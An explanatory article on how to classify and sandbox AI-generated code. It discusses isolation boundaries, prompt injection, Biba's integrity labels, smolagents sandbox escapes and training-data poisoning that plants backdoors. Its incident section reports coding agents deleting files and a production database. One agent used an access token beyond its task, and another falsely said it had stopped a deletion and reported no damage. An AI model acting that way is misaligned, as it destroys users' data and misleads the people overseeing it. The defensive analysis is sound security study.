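# Should AI-generated code be treated as trusted, adversarial or prompt-injected when choosing a sandbox?

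## How model-written code is run, and what a sandbox does

AI-generated code is code that a large language model writes in response to a request. Language models were first used in programming as assistants that suggested short pieces of code, which a programmer read, corrected and ran. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (Ge, Mei et al., 2025) traces the move from those assistants to coding agents, which run commands, edit files and test programs themselves. A coding agent is a language model in a loop that reads material, writes code or commands, has them run, and reads the results. The code often runs seconds after the model writes it, and in many cases nobody has looked at it.

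The operator is the person or company that sets up the model and runs its code. Operators commonly run this code in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the code can read, change, contact or use up. The sandbox protects the host, which is the machine and software outside it. Sandboxes vary greatly in strength, and stronger ones tend to be slower, use more memory or be less convenient. How strong a sandbox model-written code needs depends largely on whose intentions the code may reflect: the operator's, those of an outsider who got the model to read their text, or only the model's own.

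### The write-and-run loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) is a first-hand account of how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its example begins with a user who asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The agent program places this request at the end of a context, which is all the text the model is given when it writes. Before the request come general instructions, a list of the tools the model may ask for, a description of the file and network permissions, any standing instructions from the user, and the current folder.

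The model reads this context and writes either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints the README file. The agent program runs the command, adds the output to the end of the context, and sends the context back to the model, which then has the file's contents when it writes its next command. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and earlier turns stay in the context when the user sends a new request.

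A model writes commands but does not run them itself. *From model to agent* (Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam, 2026) describes OpenAI's hosted service, in which the model proposes commands and a separate program forwards them to an isolated environment and returns the output. Before a command runs, the operator can therefore insert an automatic check, ask a person, or decide where to run it.

Whatever the code prints becomes part of the context for the next piece of code. A web page, an error message or a line in a log file ends up in the same context as the operator's instructions. Data from any tool can therefore influence what an agent does later, as Podala Narasimha (2026) points out in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, and an agent with memory can carry that influence into the next session.

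### Why few people read the code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file, as a safeguard. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported that users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. In a more direct test, 1,053 paid testers worked through coding tasks that each included one plainly dangerous command among the ordinary ones. They refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. The testers had no projects of their own at stake, and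 Anthropic published the results in support of a product change, so the exact rates may not carry over to people working on their own systems, though these limitations do less to explain the decline during a session.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated classifier the default reviewer for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment, far more than the testers did, but it still let through about one in nine. Some developers never intended to read the code. In "vibe coding", the practice that Ge and colleagues survey, they judge a program by what it does when it runs, without inspecting it line by line.

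### What the code could reach

Without a sandbox, code runs with the permissions of the person or program that started it. On a programmer's laptop, it can read or delete any file the programmer can, including files that hold passwords and access keys, and send what it finds to any address on the internet. Inside a company, it can affect far more machines. Anthropic reports that in one of its own sessions, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (units of running software in a cluster of machines) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

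Open network access adds risks even when nobody intends harm. Xu and colleagues warn that code with unrestricted internet access can expose information to outside websites, accidentally access sensitive internal systems, and make credential leaks harder to prevent.

Cloud companies run programs for many customers, or tenants, on the same machines, so the code may also run alongside other people's data. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes how Amazon's Lambda service runs programs this way for hundreds of thousands of customers, with hundreds or thousands of separate compartments on each server. A program that got out of its compartment might read another customer's data, or infer it from the behaviour of the shared machine.

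### Threat models

Security engineers decide how much protection is enough by writing a threat model, a description of what needs protection, from whom, and what that party can do.

Podala Narasimha works through the example of agents that administer Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. The things to protect are the running services, the credentials the agent can reach, confidential data, the agent's own memory, and the log of who did what. The possible sources of harm include an outsider who controls some of the text the agent will read, the owner of a malicious tool, an employee with few permissions who tries to use the agent's, and "benign failure", in which the model makes a harmful mistake without an attacker. As a premise for design, the paper assumes that once an attack through hostile text succeeds, the attacker chooses everything the agent does next. This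 rules out any control that depends on the model behaving well. The paper doesn't report a measured success rate for such attacks.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), a comparison of five sandbox products, uses a narrower threat model, in which a single operator trusts their own machines but does not fully trust the AI-generated Python they run on them. The comparison leaves out other tenants and attacks that recover data from the traces it leaves in shared processor hardware. Lambda's designers had to account for both. A sandbox that is adequate for a single operator may therefore be inadequate on a server that runs many strangers' programs, even if the Python inside it is the same.

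### Four kinds of isolation boundary

The isolation boundary is the mechanism that separates sandboxed code from the host. In most designs, it depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files and devices. A program opens a file or sends data by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Because the kernel controls the whole machine, a program that exploits a bug in the host's kernel may be able to take over everything on the host. A sandbox escape occurs when sandboxed code gains access to the host, or to a network that the sandbox should have blocked.

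A **restricted interpreter** is a program that reads code and carries it out without letting it make system calls. Pydantic's *Monty*, an experimental interpreter for code that AI agents write, runs a subset of Python. Code in Monty cannot open a file, use the network or read environment variables, where programs often keep passwords, unless the developer supplies a function that allows it. Pydantic says Monty starts in a few microseconds, compared with hundreds of milliseconds for a container-based sandbox. The main drawback is limited compatibility. Amazon ruled out language-level isolation for Lambda because its customers needed to run arbitrary programs. The interpreter and every function the developer connects to it must also be free of flaws.

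A **container** is a group of ordinary processes to which the host's kernel shows a restricted view of the machine. On Linux, as Agache and colleagues explain, the kernel hides other processes and network devices from the container, caps its memory and processor time, gives it a separate file tree, and can refuse some of its system calls. The container has no kernel of its own. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that the kernel version inside Daytona, a sandbox product that uses containers, matched the host's exactly. The host's kernel must therefore be free of flaws, at least in every part that the container can still call. That part is difficult to narrow because ordinary software needs many system calls. A typical installation of Ubuntu Linux uses 224 different ones. The developers of gVisor, a competing design, describe code in this position as "only one system call away from host compromise".

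gVisor is the best-known **user-space kernel**. It places a second kernel, the Sentry, between the code and the host's kernel, and runs it as an ordinary application without special power over the machine. When the sandboxed code makes a system call, the Sentry intercepts it and handles it. If the code asks for its own process number, for example, the Sentry looks the number up in its own table and makes no call to the host. Other requests do need the host, and for these the Sentry makes calls of its own from a restricted list, which Andronchik and Lokhmakov found to contain 84 system calls. gVisor's *Security Model* states as a principle that no call from the code passes straight through. The Sentry must be free of flaws, though one flaw there is not enough for a full escape by this route: an attacker who broke it would still need a second flaw in the host's kernel, reachable from inside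 the Sentry's restrictions. In return, code cannot use any Linux feature that gVisor's developers have not rebuilt.

A **microVM** is a small virtual machine that gives the code its own guest kernel, running on virtual hardware that the processor keeps separate from the host. Even if the code takes over the guest kernel, it remains inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel reaches disks and networks through the virtual machine monitor, a program on the host that imitates a few simple devices. Firecracker, the monitor Amazon built for Lambda, works with KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines, and the isolation depends on both being free of flaws. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, while QEMU, an older and more general monitor, has more than 1.4 million; KVM adds about 120,000 in either case. Amazon also runs Firecracker under container-style restrictions,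 in case a guest breaks into it. Each microVM has a memory overhead of under 5 megabytes and starts in under 125 milliseconds.

gVisor's developers write that "a sandbox is not a substitute for a secure architecture". Containers, gVisor and microVMs all have published vulnerabilities, and even a flawless boundary would let the code use everything inside the sandbox. If the operator puts a customer database and an open internet connection there, the code can send the database out without escaping. A sandbox also restricts only what runs inside it. Bolin notes that Codex applies its sandbox to its own shell tool and leaves tools from outside servers to enforce their own limits.

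### Who could have shaped the code

Prompt injection is text in the model's context, written by someone other than the operator, that the model follows as if it were an instruction. The software-security foundation OWASP distinguishes two types in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in its list of risks. Direct injection comes in the user's own input, while indirect injection comes from an outside source such as a website or a file.

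The same ten lines of Python, which open a spreadsheet, add up a column and save a chart, could be written in different circumstances. An analyst may have asked for them, using a model they chose and a spreadsheet they made. An agent may have written them after reading a supplier's website and a dozen emails. Or a stranger may have requested them through a public service that runs code for thousands of tenants. The operator usually has to choose the sandbox before the model writes the code, so they cannot count on getting only these ten lines.

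How strong a sandbox code needs depends on who could have influenced the code, and practice already varies accordingly. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer akingscote (2026) judges that an off-the-shelf sandbox may be enough for a coding agent on a programmer's own machine, while tests of a model's hacking ability need a system of controls around the sandbox.

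## What it means to call code trusted, adversarial or prompt-injected

Code is trusted if the operator is prepared to run it with their own permissions. It is adversarial if the operator assumes a capable author wrote it to do harm. It is prompt-injected if an ordinary model wrote it after an attacker influenced the model's context. Operators usually have to choose a label before the code exists, so they base it on where the code will come from rather than what it does.

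### Trusted, trustworthy and correct

Security engineers use "trusted" more narrowly than people do in everyday speech. Anderson's *Security Engineering* adopts a definition from the US National Security Agency (NSA), in which a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, while a trustworthy component is one that won't fail. His example of someone who is trusted but not trustworthy is an NSA employee who sells secret key material to a foreign diplomat.

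By this definition, any code that runs without a sandbox is trusted, because it can do whatever the operator can do. A developer who turns off permission checks trusts every command in the session, including commands they would have refused if asked. Whether the code deserves that trust is a separate question that takes evidence to answer. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, calls a system trustworthy only if someone can validate its behaviour convincingly, for example through formal analysis or code review.

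Trusted code can be incorrect. An analyst's own script may add up the wrong column, but that is no reason to suspect the analyst of sabotage. Conversely, a program can draw a correct chart while copying the spreadsheet to a stranger's server, and testing the chart would not reveal the copying. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, point out that a model may misread the user's intentions or make unnecessary tool calls even when all its data is trusted, and that the consequences can resemble those of an attack.

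### Unknown code and hostile code

Untrusted code is code that the operator cannot vouch for, though most of it is probably harmless. Adversarial code is code that the operator assumes is hostile. People often treat the two terms as equivalent because standard security advice is to handle untrusted code as if it were adversarial. Shirey writes that a component of unknown or suspicious origin "must be treated as deliberately malicious". This is sensible advice for a designer who cannot tell good components from bad ones, but it is a decision about how to handle uncertainty.

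Shirey's glossary has another class, "benign", for components that hold sensitive permissions but do not enforce security on anything else. The designer trusts a benign component not to break the rules on purpose, and assumes that its accidents are unlikely to affect the security of the whole system. Many operators in effect treat their model's code as benign. The assumption about accidents is hard to defend when an agent can reach a whole cluster of machines, as Claude could at Anthropic.

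### Prompt injection as a route to hostile code

"Prompt-injected" describes how code became hostile, not a level of hostility between trusted and adversarial. If the injection fully succeeds, the attacker decides what the code does, and the host needs the same protection as if the attacker had written it. If the model ignores the injected text, the code is whatever the operator asked for. The operator rarely knows which happened, so the choice of sandbox has to depend on whether an attacker could have influenced the model's context.

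The route still matters for defence because an injection has to succeed before any hostile code exists, which gives the operator an earlier chance to stop it.

Hostile text can also influence code without giving an instruction. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, a 2026 paper, calls this "judgment manipulation", in which content in the context subtly steers the agent's reasoning and changes its decisions. For example, a web page might falsely recommend an unsafe charting library to a coding agent. This is not prompt injection in the strict sense, because the model follows no planted instruction, but the resulting code could be just as harmful.

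The basic problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare gave it permission to write files there. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

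Nobody had tampered with the compiler. Hardy argues that its code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when Tymshare added the extra permission. The compiler then had both its own authority and the user's, with no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone without that authority misled it. Hardy's solution was to replace file names with capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. A user without permission to write to the billing file would have had no token to give the compiler.

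A coding agent is in a similar position, because it uses the operator's permissions while it reads text from other people. It is also easier to mislead than the compiler, which took only a file name from the user. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to older security flaws caused by computers keeping programs and data in the same memory. Language models blur the distinction between instructions and data further, since any text an agent reads can affect its plans. Capabilities would therefore solve only part of the problem. An agent that properly holds one token for a customer database and another for the network could still be persuaded to send the database out.

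### Aim, skill and influence

The three labels combine facts about code that are better considered separately: what its author is trying to do, how skilled the author is, and who could have influenced the author.

The author's aim affects what kind of harm to expect. Code with no harmful purpose may fill a disk or delete the wrong folder, but is unlikely to contain a working attack on the host's kernel. The author's skill affects which isolation boundaries will hold. A hostile author with little skill depends on published flaws, many of which the operator can remove by installing updates, while a highly skilled author may find new flaws.

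Calling code "adversarial" implies both a harmful aim and considerable skill. With model-written code, the aim and the skill can come from different sources. A user who cannot program may provide the aim while the model provides the skill. An attacker who plants text in a web page may leave the programming to the model or include finished code for it to copy.

The operator has to consider the aims and skills of anyone who could have influenced the code. Influence is easier to record than aims or skills, because the operator can list everything that entered the model's context but cannot observe a stranger's intentions and can only estimate their ability.

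### Biba's integrity rule

In MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force, Kenneth Biba developed a rule for tracking influence. Earlier work on military computers had concentrated on who could read secret information. Biba was concerned with sabotage, in which someone changes information that other people rely on. He gave every program and file an integrity level and compared several policies for using them.

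Under his low-water-mark policy, a program's level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. If program *s* reads file *o*, and *il* stands for integrity level, the program's new level is:

*il′(s) = min(il(s), il(o))*

The program may then change only files at or below its new level, and call only other programs at or below that level. Biba proved that information cannot move upwards under this policy. After reading a file, a program is at or below the file's level, and it can write only to files at or below its own. So however many programs and files the information passes through, the last file's level cannot be higher than the first's.

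For model-written code, the model is the program and the code is the file it writes. The code's integrity label, which marks how far the operator can trust it, is therefore:

*label(code) = min(label(model), label(instructions), label(request), label(everything read))*

This version lets a file's level fall when a less trusted program writes to it. Biba thought this was a poor way to protect a computer system, because it makes improper changes visible without preventing them. Making them visible is enough for choosing a sandbox, since the operator can apply the label before running the code.

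Biba also treated running a file as reading it, because the computer takes its instructions from the file. A process that runs low-integrity code therefore drops to the code's integrity level and may no longer change anything above that level. A sandbox is one way to enforce that limit.

Several recent designs for AI agents use the same principle. In *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024), combined information counts as trusted only if all its sources are trusted. Costa and colleagues give a model's reply the lowest integrity of anything in its context, including its tool descriptions, because they cannot trace precisely how labels should pass through a language model. In *SPA* (2026), a security design for agents that keep information between requests, rewriting untrusted text does not raise its integrity, so a summary of a low-integrity email is also low-integrity.

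The rule passes labels along but does not determine the initial ones. Biba assumed that someone had already checked that each program behaved properly, and he left other methods to deal with flaws inside a program. An operator who uses the rule must likewise decide how far to trust the model. If the model's label is low, all the code it writes gets a low label, even when every other input comes from the operator.

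The rule covers changes to information, not the disclosure of secrets. Under Biba's policy, a low-integrity program may still read a high-integrity file, even one that lists salaries. Costa and colleagues use a separate confidentiality label to control where such information can go.

### The spreadsheet example

Suppose an operator asks an agent to chart the monthly totals in a spreadsheet. The agent reads the file, writes ten lines of Python and runs them. This example needs only three levels, based on who could have written a piece of text: "operator" if only the operator could have, "customer" if an identified customer could have, and "public" if anyone could have. The model and its standing instructions are at the operator level for now.

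| What the agent reads | Label of the request | Lowest label of the material read | Label of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own spreadsheet | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| A spreadsheet that a customer uploaded | Operator | Customer | Customer |
| The operator's own spreadsheet and a public web page about charts | Operator | Public | Public |

The agent might write the same ten lines in all three cases. A customer or public label means that someone other than the operator had a chance to influence the code, but it is not evidence of an attack.

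A file's label depends on who wrote its contents, not just on who owns it. If the operator's spreadsheet contains comments that members of the public typed into a website, the file belongs at the public level.

The label also depends on the order of events. If the agent writes the Python from the operator's request alone, before it opens the customer's file, the code keeps the operator label, although the customer still controls the data that the code processes. Once the program prints a column heading or an error message that contains text from the file, that text enters the agent's context, and the next program the agent writes has the customer label.

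Reading the web page lowers the label for the rest of the session. In *APPA* (2026), another system that tracks labels for agents, the label on a sequence of steps can only stay the same or fall. A new session with an empty context could start again at the operator level, unless the agent carries over memory from the old one. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) tracks this memory as another route for untrusted data.

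A single level doesn't identify who could have influenced the data. Costa and colleagues also describe labels that list everyone who could have contributed to a piece of data. For the third row of the table, the list would contain the operator and the people who could edit the web page. The operator could then treat a charting library's official documentation differently from an anonymous forum post, even though both are outside sources.

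### Hard cases

**A person skims the code before it runs.** Review can justify a higher label if the reviewer understands what the code does, including what it calls. A quick look is much weaker evidence. The paid testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the plainly dangerous commands, and a carefully disguised one would presumably be harder to spot. Approving the code makes it trusted in Anderson's sense but no more trustworthy, so skimmed code should keep the label it already had.

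**Harmless code installs an outside package.** The agent's ten lines may come entirely from trusted inputs, but one line could download a charting package that strangers wrote. Biba discussed a similar problem, in which an important military program calls a sabotaged routine from a shared library. Running code counts as reading it, so the process falls to the package's level once the package runs. The operator therefore needs to choose a sandbox for everything that will run, including any packages that the first one installs.

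This reasoning, applied literally, would also lower the label of almost any program, since few operators wrote their own Python interpreter or operating system. Operators give those a high label because they have decided to rely on them. They can also decide to rely on a particular version of a charting package, but when an agent picks a package during a task, the operator has not made that decision.

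**A hostile user asks for harmful code.** On a public service, a user could ask for a program that attacks the machine it runs on. If the service allows users to request any program, the model has followed its instructions correctly and nobody has injected a prompt. The code is still adversarial, and it combines the user's aim with the model's skill. The integrity rule gives it a public label because a member of the public requested it.

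Some security designs for agents would miss this case. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are trusted, and Zhang and colleagues assume that the user's direct requests are benign. Both assumptions are reasonable for a personal assistant whose user is also the person it protects. On a public service, designs based on them would give a hostile stranger's request the same label as the operator's instructions. Hardy's compiler is a closer example, because the user who ran it was the person who misled it.

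### When every label falls

Biba himself raised the main objection to the low-water-mark rule. He wrote that it had "rather disagreeable behavior" because a program that read one low-level file could lose the ability to change the files it needed, and could recover only by restarting. In the variant where files' levels can also drop, he warned, careless programs could bring everything down to the system's lowest level. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls the modern form of this problem "label creep".

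A coding agent can reach the lowest level within a minute by looking up documentation or reading an error message from an outside package. Everything it writes afterwards is labelled public. If nearly all code ends up with that label, it no longer helps the operator choose between sandboxes.

One response is that the low label is often accurate. Whoever wrote the web page could have influenced the code, and knowing that most web pages are harmless does not identify the dangerous ones. On this view, frequent public labels are a reason to use one strict sandbox by default.

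Another response is to track influence more precisely. Biba noted that a record of the data a program used could refine the program's label. Costa and colleagues describe a similar method that Siddiqui and colleagues developed for language models. It identifies which messages influenced a reply, regenerates the reply from those messages alone, and bases the label on them. This gives a weaker guarantee. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, notes that strict tracking is sound but often marks too much as untrusted, while selective tracking gives up some soundness to make agents more useful. Attackers would have good reason to look for influences that selective tracking misses.

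Operators can also avoid having to give the code a less trusted label by keeping untrusted text away from the model that writes it, though this somewhat limits what the agent can do.

The objection has less force for choosing a sandbox than for deciding which actions an agent may take. In the system that Costa and colleagues built, an untrusted label can stop an agent from sending an email, so a single web page may prevent it from finishing its task. If the label only determines the sandbox, the code still runs. Running the charting script in one of Amazon's microVMs would add a fraction of a second and use little memory, so an overly cautious label would do little harm. Such a label matters more for code that has to change a live customer database. That code can do damage through the access it needs, however strong the sandbox, so if it has a public label, the operator has to decide whether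 to run it at all.

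## The argument that the model is a controlled source

Biba's rule leaves the operator to decide how far to trust the model itself. The controlled-source argument is a case for trusting it about as much as a careless colleague, whose code may be wrong but won't contain an attack. In its strongest form, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The operator chose a known model from a known provider.
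2. The model has no aim of its own to do harm.
3. The operator controls everything the model reads.
4. Its code therefore contains mistakes, not attacks, and the sandbox needs to contain only mistakes.

If the premises are true, the model, its instructions, the request and the reading material all have the operator label, and so does the code.

A mistake can do as much damage as an attack, but it is very unlikely to include a working sandbox escape. An operator who expects only mistakes can therefore accept a sandbox that a skilled attacker could break, as long as the sandbox keeps ordinary commands away from files they shouldn't touch.

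### smolagents and Hermetic

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, came close to this argument in the documentation for smolagents, its library for agents that act by writing Python. By default, smolagents ran the model's code on the user's machine, in a restricted interpreter that Hugging Face wrote. The interpreter carries out code one operation at a time, loads only packages on an approved list, and stops loops that run too long.

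An early edition of *Secure code execution*, Hugging Face's tutorial for the library, conceded that a model trained for malicious purposes could still do damage, for example by using an approved image package to fill the disk with pictures. It called this "certainly not likely if you've chosen the LLM engine yourself", which is close to the first premise. A 2025 edition called the risk from a compromised model "extremely low" for well-known models on secure infrastructure. It added that targeted malicious code would require a supply chain attack, in which someone tampers with the model before it reaches the user.

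The same edition lists four sources of harmful code: ordinary model error, a compromised model, prompt injection from a malicious website, and hostile users of a public agent. Injection and hostile users can produce targeted malicious code without a compromised model, so the list contradicts the claim about supply chain attacks. Hugging Face also did not draw the argument's conclusion. It wrote that isolating the code from the local environment was the only secure way to run it, and recommended a remote sandbox to cautious users.

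The current wording is firmer. In *smolagents 1.25.0*, the description of the May 2026 release, Roucher (2026) advises users to run agent code in a sandbox, with no exception for well-known models. He writes that the local interpreter can be bypassed and "must not be used as a security boundary". Hugging Face's technical reference, *Python code executors*, likewise directs anyone running untrusted code to use a remote executor.

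Hermetic is a Python tool that blocks network connections, file changes and the launching of other programs. It replaces the Python functions that normally perform these actions, inside the same process as the code it restricts. Hermetic's *Threat Model* distinguishes "accidental side-effects" from untrusted code. The developers consider Hermetic sufficient by itself for accidental side effects, including those of "poorly-behaved-but-not-malicious LLMs", such as an agent that decides to install a package without asking. For untrusted code, they tell users to run it inside a container, gVisor or another operating-system sandbox, because hostile code in the same process can undo Hermetic's restrictions.

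Hermetic's developers make a more careful claim than Hugging Face did in 2025. They don't estimate how likely a model is to be malicious, and leave operators to work out which problem applies. The problem can change during a session, once the agent reads a stranger's web page.

### Poisoned models

The first premise depends on the provider's reputation. A well-known provider has a security team, and its many users would probably notice if its model regularly wrote malicious programs. However, much of a model's training data comes from the public web, where an attacker can plant documents to change how the finished model behaves. This attack, called data poisoning, can create a backdoor, where the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its context.

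Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each document contained the opening of an ordinary text, the trigger, and then random gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They also made some variations in the amount of clean text and ran each combination three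 times, training 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and succeeded with 250 at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The team measured success by how much less predictable the model's output became after the trigger. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly broken, and the increase exceeded 200 in every model trained on 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

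The absolute number of poisoned examples also mattered most in fine-tuning, the later training that teaches a model how to respond to requests. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

These results remove one reason for confidence in the first premise, because a provider can't count on a huge training set to dilute a few hundred bad documents. They do not show that anyone has planted a working backdoor in a commercial coding model. Producing gibberish is much simpler than writing malicious code in circumstances an attacker has chosen, and Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would take more documents. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the initial training would survive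 later safety training. In a separate experiment with a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

A backdoor also needs a trigger. If the trigger is an unusual phrase that the attacker must supply, an operator can block it by keeping outside text away from the model. If the trigger is an ordinary part of the work, such as the name of a common database, controlling the context offers no protection. Testing the model beforehand would probably miss the backdoor in either case, because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Hugging Face was reasonable to call this risk low, but nobody has measured it well enough to justify calling it "extremely low".

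The operator also may not know exactly which model is running. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, a study of errors in model-written code, Churilov (2026) requested a DeepSeek model by a general name that nominally meant version V3.2, but replies from the same period carried the identifier of a V4 model. DeepSeek's public service does not let customers fix a version, so the provider can replace the model an operator has tested.

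### Two flaws in the smolagents interpreter

GitLab's advisory *CVE-2025-5120* (July 2025) described a sandbox escape in the smolagents interpreter, with the maximum severity score of 10. Code could use approved packages and functions to run any command on the host. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 1.17.0.

The security company JFrog published a second escape, CVE-2025-9959, that September. According to its *Smolagents Local Python Sandbox Escape* (2025), the interpreter did not fully check code's access to some of Python's internal attributes. The flaw has a severity score of 7.6 and affects versions before 1.21.0. JFrog says an attacker must first use prompt injection to trick the agent into writing malicious code. The attacker does not need to compromise the model, contrary to what Hugging Face had written earlier that year.

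JFrog's demonstration covers only half of that route, because it passes hostile code directly to the interpreter instead of having a model write it. *Autonomous AI Agents* (Williams, 2025), an article for the security consultancy NCC Group, supplies some of the missing evidence. Williams copied the settings from an example in Hugging Face's course on agents, which add several popular data-analysis packages to the approved list, including some that can read and write files. His test script, set to use OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, asked the model for code that read existing files and created a new one. This worked, though not every time. The model was well known and nobody had poisoned it, and the code didn't need to exploit a flaw in the interpreter because it used only approved packages.

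Williams gave these instructions as the user, so his test shows what someone who controls the prompt can get from a model. It gives little evidence of how often a model would obey text hidden in a web page. Outsiders do place such text in what agents read, and this is the most common way the third premise fails.

NVD's *CVE-2026-4963 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the fix for JFrog's flaw as incomplete in a development version of smolagents 1.25.0. Remote executors can also be vulnerable. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Smolagents package* lists a 2025 flaw in the remote executor that could let an attacker run code by exploiting how it decoded incoming data.

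None of this refutes the controlled-source argument. If the model has no harmful aim and reads only the operator's text, nobody will write an exploit, and the interpreter's flaws may never be used. The flaws matter if the operator is wrong about either premise, because a sandbox chosen to contain mistakes gives little protection against an attacker.

### Accidental deletions

Even an operator who accepts the whole argument needs a sandbox, because mistakes by coding agents already destroy data. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* took the account from a Reddit post that the developer later removed, so the developer is the only source. The reported cause is plausible. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*,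 the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, which are links that look like folders but lead elsewhere on the disk. It treated them as ordinary folders, followed them into the live project and deleted what it found. It also damaged the project's Git repository, which held the history of the files.

CNews' *ИИ Claude уничтожил 116 ГБ проектов программиста, который попросил почистить временные файлы* (2026) reports a similar loss, which a Windows user described on GitHub the following month. The user had asked Claude Code to analyse a machine-learning competition. One of its helper agents decided to clear temporary files, got the command wrong, and spent about 50 minutes deleting personal files instead. The user lost most of 116 gigabytes. When the user tried to stop the task, the agent replied that it had stopped, but the deletion continued. Claude Code then checked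 that the main folders still existed and concluded that nothing was wrong, although it had already emptied them.

The damage can extend well beyond one computer. On 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds and one request to the company's cloud provider, according to the founder's account in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had been working in a separate test environment when it ran into a problem with its login details. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent then used an access token that was meant for a narrow purpose but had broad permissions. The provider did not ask for confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the database.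 It is debatable whether this was a plain mistake, since the agent took a drastic step that nobody had requested, and models sometimes overstep their instructions without any attacker.

It is not always clear who or what is to blame in these cases. After a Swedish television production lost a finished season in October 2026, unnamed sources told a newspaper that an AI agent had deleted it. But the broadcaster investigated and blamed "the human factor", according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

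*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, identifies 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. РИАМО's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома*, a Russian news report on the research, gives more figures. Cyera examined 7,246 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026, of which 344 concerned companies. It confirmed real damage in 137 cases, 65 of which involved deleted data. In nearly all of them, the agent had access to a command line or code repository and did not ask for confirmation before running dangerous commands.

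Cyera sells products that control what AI agents can do, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its count also can't be turned into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agent sessions ended without trouble or how many accidents went unreported. Still, the count shows that these accidents are too common for an operator to plan as if they won't happen.

### Invented package names

Models also often name software packages that do not exist. Python and JavaScript programmers install packages from public registries, where almost anyone can publish one under an unused name. In an attack called slopsquatting, an attacker registers a name that a model has invented, and the next person or agent to install the package runs the attacker's code.

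To measure how often models invent package names, Churilov gave five models from four providers nearly 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026 and collected 199,840 replies. He checked every unfamiliar name against the live registries, using two methods on two days. The models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and between 2.2% and 3.4% of replies contained at least one invented name. In the 2024 study he repeated, commercial models averaged 5.2% and open models 21.7%. The open model he tested, from DeepSeek, now performs about as well as the commercial ones.

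Churilov's earlier drafts reported rates about a quarter higher. They used outdated package lists and counted some correct code as wrong, because Python packages often have one name for installation and another for use inside a program. The corrected rates could still be too low, since the questions came from the 2024 study and newer models may have seen them in training. Agents that can search a registry before installing anything might make fewer errors, but he did not test them.

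Even a small rate adds up over a long session. If an agent wrote fifty unrelated programs and each had a 2.2% to 3.4% chance of containing an invented name, the chance of at least one would be between 67% and 82%:

*1 − (1 − 0.022)^50 ≈ 0.67* and *1 − (1 − 0.034)^50 ≈ 0.82*

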